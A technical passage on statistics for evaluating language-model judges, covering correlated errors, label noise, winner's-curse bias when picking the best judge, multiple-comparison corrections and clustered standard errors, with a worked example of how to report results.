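*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the strongest dependence among the most accurate judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better response in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

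Wrong reference labels could produce the same figures. If 5% of the labels were wrong, three judges with independent mistakes and about 97% true accuracy would appear to have 92% accuracy and an error correlation of about 0.56. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of label noise and found it small, but they tested a group of much weaker judges, for which a few bad labels matter less.

Shared mistakes can also create false significance. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on samples of 100 response pairs. Treating the votes as 1,000 observations gave a significant result in 79% of samples from one category, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation. In 28% of the samples, only the first test was significant. For two other categories, this happened in at most 2% of samples. Combining the judges' votes into one number per item before testing is the safe approach.

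Judges of quite different designs can share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. It checked how three language models had answered the items on which Jev made its 12 most confident errors in each of seven datasets with graded labels. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the mistakes were unrelated, about 50% would have done so, based on how often each model gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and human label.

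Part of this overlap may come from the human labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible answers. The overlap was also smaller when Rao and Callison-Burch counted all of Jev's errors, not just the confident ones. It then exceeded the overlap expected from unrelated mistakes by 9 to 34 points, depending on the dataset. They also tested using Jev's verdict where its confidence was high and a language model's verdict elsewhere. Even with the most favourable threshold, this never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, because the language models were rarely right where Jev was confidently wrong.

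Han and Kim encountered a similar ambiguity in their preregistered study of judges on Chatbot Arena votes. On items where none of the three judges, each from a different company, declared a tie, all three disagreed with the human vote 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share errors, but each item had only one vote, and three good judges would all disagree with a voter who had unusual taste.

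Unusual votes could explain the whole excess if about a quarter of voters chose the response that most people would reject. That share seems high, since the 81% agreement between two people on MT-Bench corresponds to a share of about 11%. Shared bias therefore probably explains some of the excess. A second and third vote on a few hundred items would help settle this.

Han and Kim also tested whether a second judge can confirm a conclusion about which chatbot is better. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the two judges closest to the human ranking, were each wrong about only one of 23 pairs, but it was the same pair, so checking one against the other did not help. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on 7. Requiring Haiku to agree left 8 conclusions, of which 7 were right. A second judge can expose a bad judge, but many conclusions are lost, and two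 judges that agree may share a bias.

### Choosing the best of many judges

Suppose 21 judges each have a true accuracy of 80%, and we test them on 400 independent items. If their mistakes are unrelated, the top score will exceed 80% by about 3.8 percentage points on average, purely by chance, because the expected maximum of 21 normal draws is 1.9 standard errors above the mean. Different prompts for the same model count as separate judges, as do settings that a researcher tried and discarded.

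Shared mistakes reduce this bias, since an unusually hard set of items lowers all the scores together. With an error correlation of 0.39, the winner's score would be about 3 points too high. Clustered items increase the bias. If the 400 items had a design effect of 4, both figures would double.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias on 14 language-model leaderboards and finds that the leaders' scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for a benchmark with 50 tasks and 81 models, and the smallest was for one with 988 tasks. These leaderboards rank models at tasks such as programming, but the same arithmetic applies to judges.

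The simplest remedy is to choose the judge on one set of labelled items and report its score on another set that played no part in the choice. If the items are clustered, the two sets must not share any source texts, or some of the chance error that favoured the chosen judge on the first set will carry over to the second. Only the chosen judge and perhaps the runner-up have to label the new items, so most of the extra cost is human annotation.

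If there are no fresh items, a bootstrap can estimate the bias. Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a sample smaller than the dataset (268 items out of 500, for example) and find the winner on that sample. They subtract the winner's score on the full dataset from its score on the sample, average these differences, and scale the average down to the size of the full dataset. In a check with half of each benchmark's tasks held out, this correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Xu and colleagues warn that the method can overcorrect when the real differences are about as large as the noise.

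Correcting the winner's score doesn't show that the winner is better than the others. Among 21 judges there are 210 pairs, so if all the judges were equally good, about ten pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest of $M$ p-values with 0.05/$M$, the next with 0.05/($M$−1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 8 of 27 comparisons between Jev and the language models were significant, and 4 remained so after this correction. Resampling whole groups of answers that shared a prompt, question or context left all 8 significant.

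A researcher should correct for all 210 pairwise comparisons, not just the 20 between the winner and its rivals, because the same data were used to pick the winner. Or the researcher should name two finalists and compare them once on new items.

### A worked report

Suppose two judges rate 1,600 summaries of 100 articles. Judge A is closer to the experts' mean rating on 480 summaries, the judges tie on 720, and judge B is closer on 400. A's lead is 5 percentage points. If the correlation within articles is 0.2, clustering changes the result considerably:

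| | Summaries treated as independent | Clustered by article |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.9 points | 3.7 points |
| 95% interval | 1.4 to 8.6 | −2.3 to 12.3 |
| p-value | 0.007 | 0.18 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of this size, the researcher would need about 430 articles with 16 summaries each, about 6,900 summaries in total. If every summary came from a different article, about 1,700 would be enough.

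Miller recommends printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions. A report of this comparison could read:

> Judge A was closer than judge B to the mean rating of three experts on 480 of 1,600 summaries (30%), tied on 720 (45%) and was further away on 400 (25%). Its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 5 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 12, clustered by 100 articles). We selected both judges on a separate set of articles and made no other comparisons on these data. The interval includes uncertainty from the sampling of articles, but not from the choice of experts or summarisation systems.
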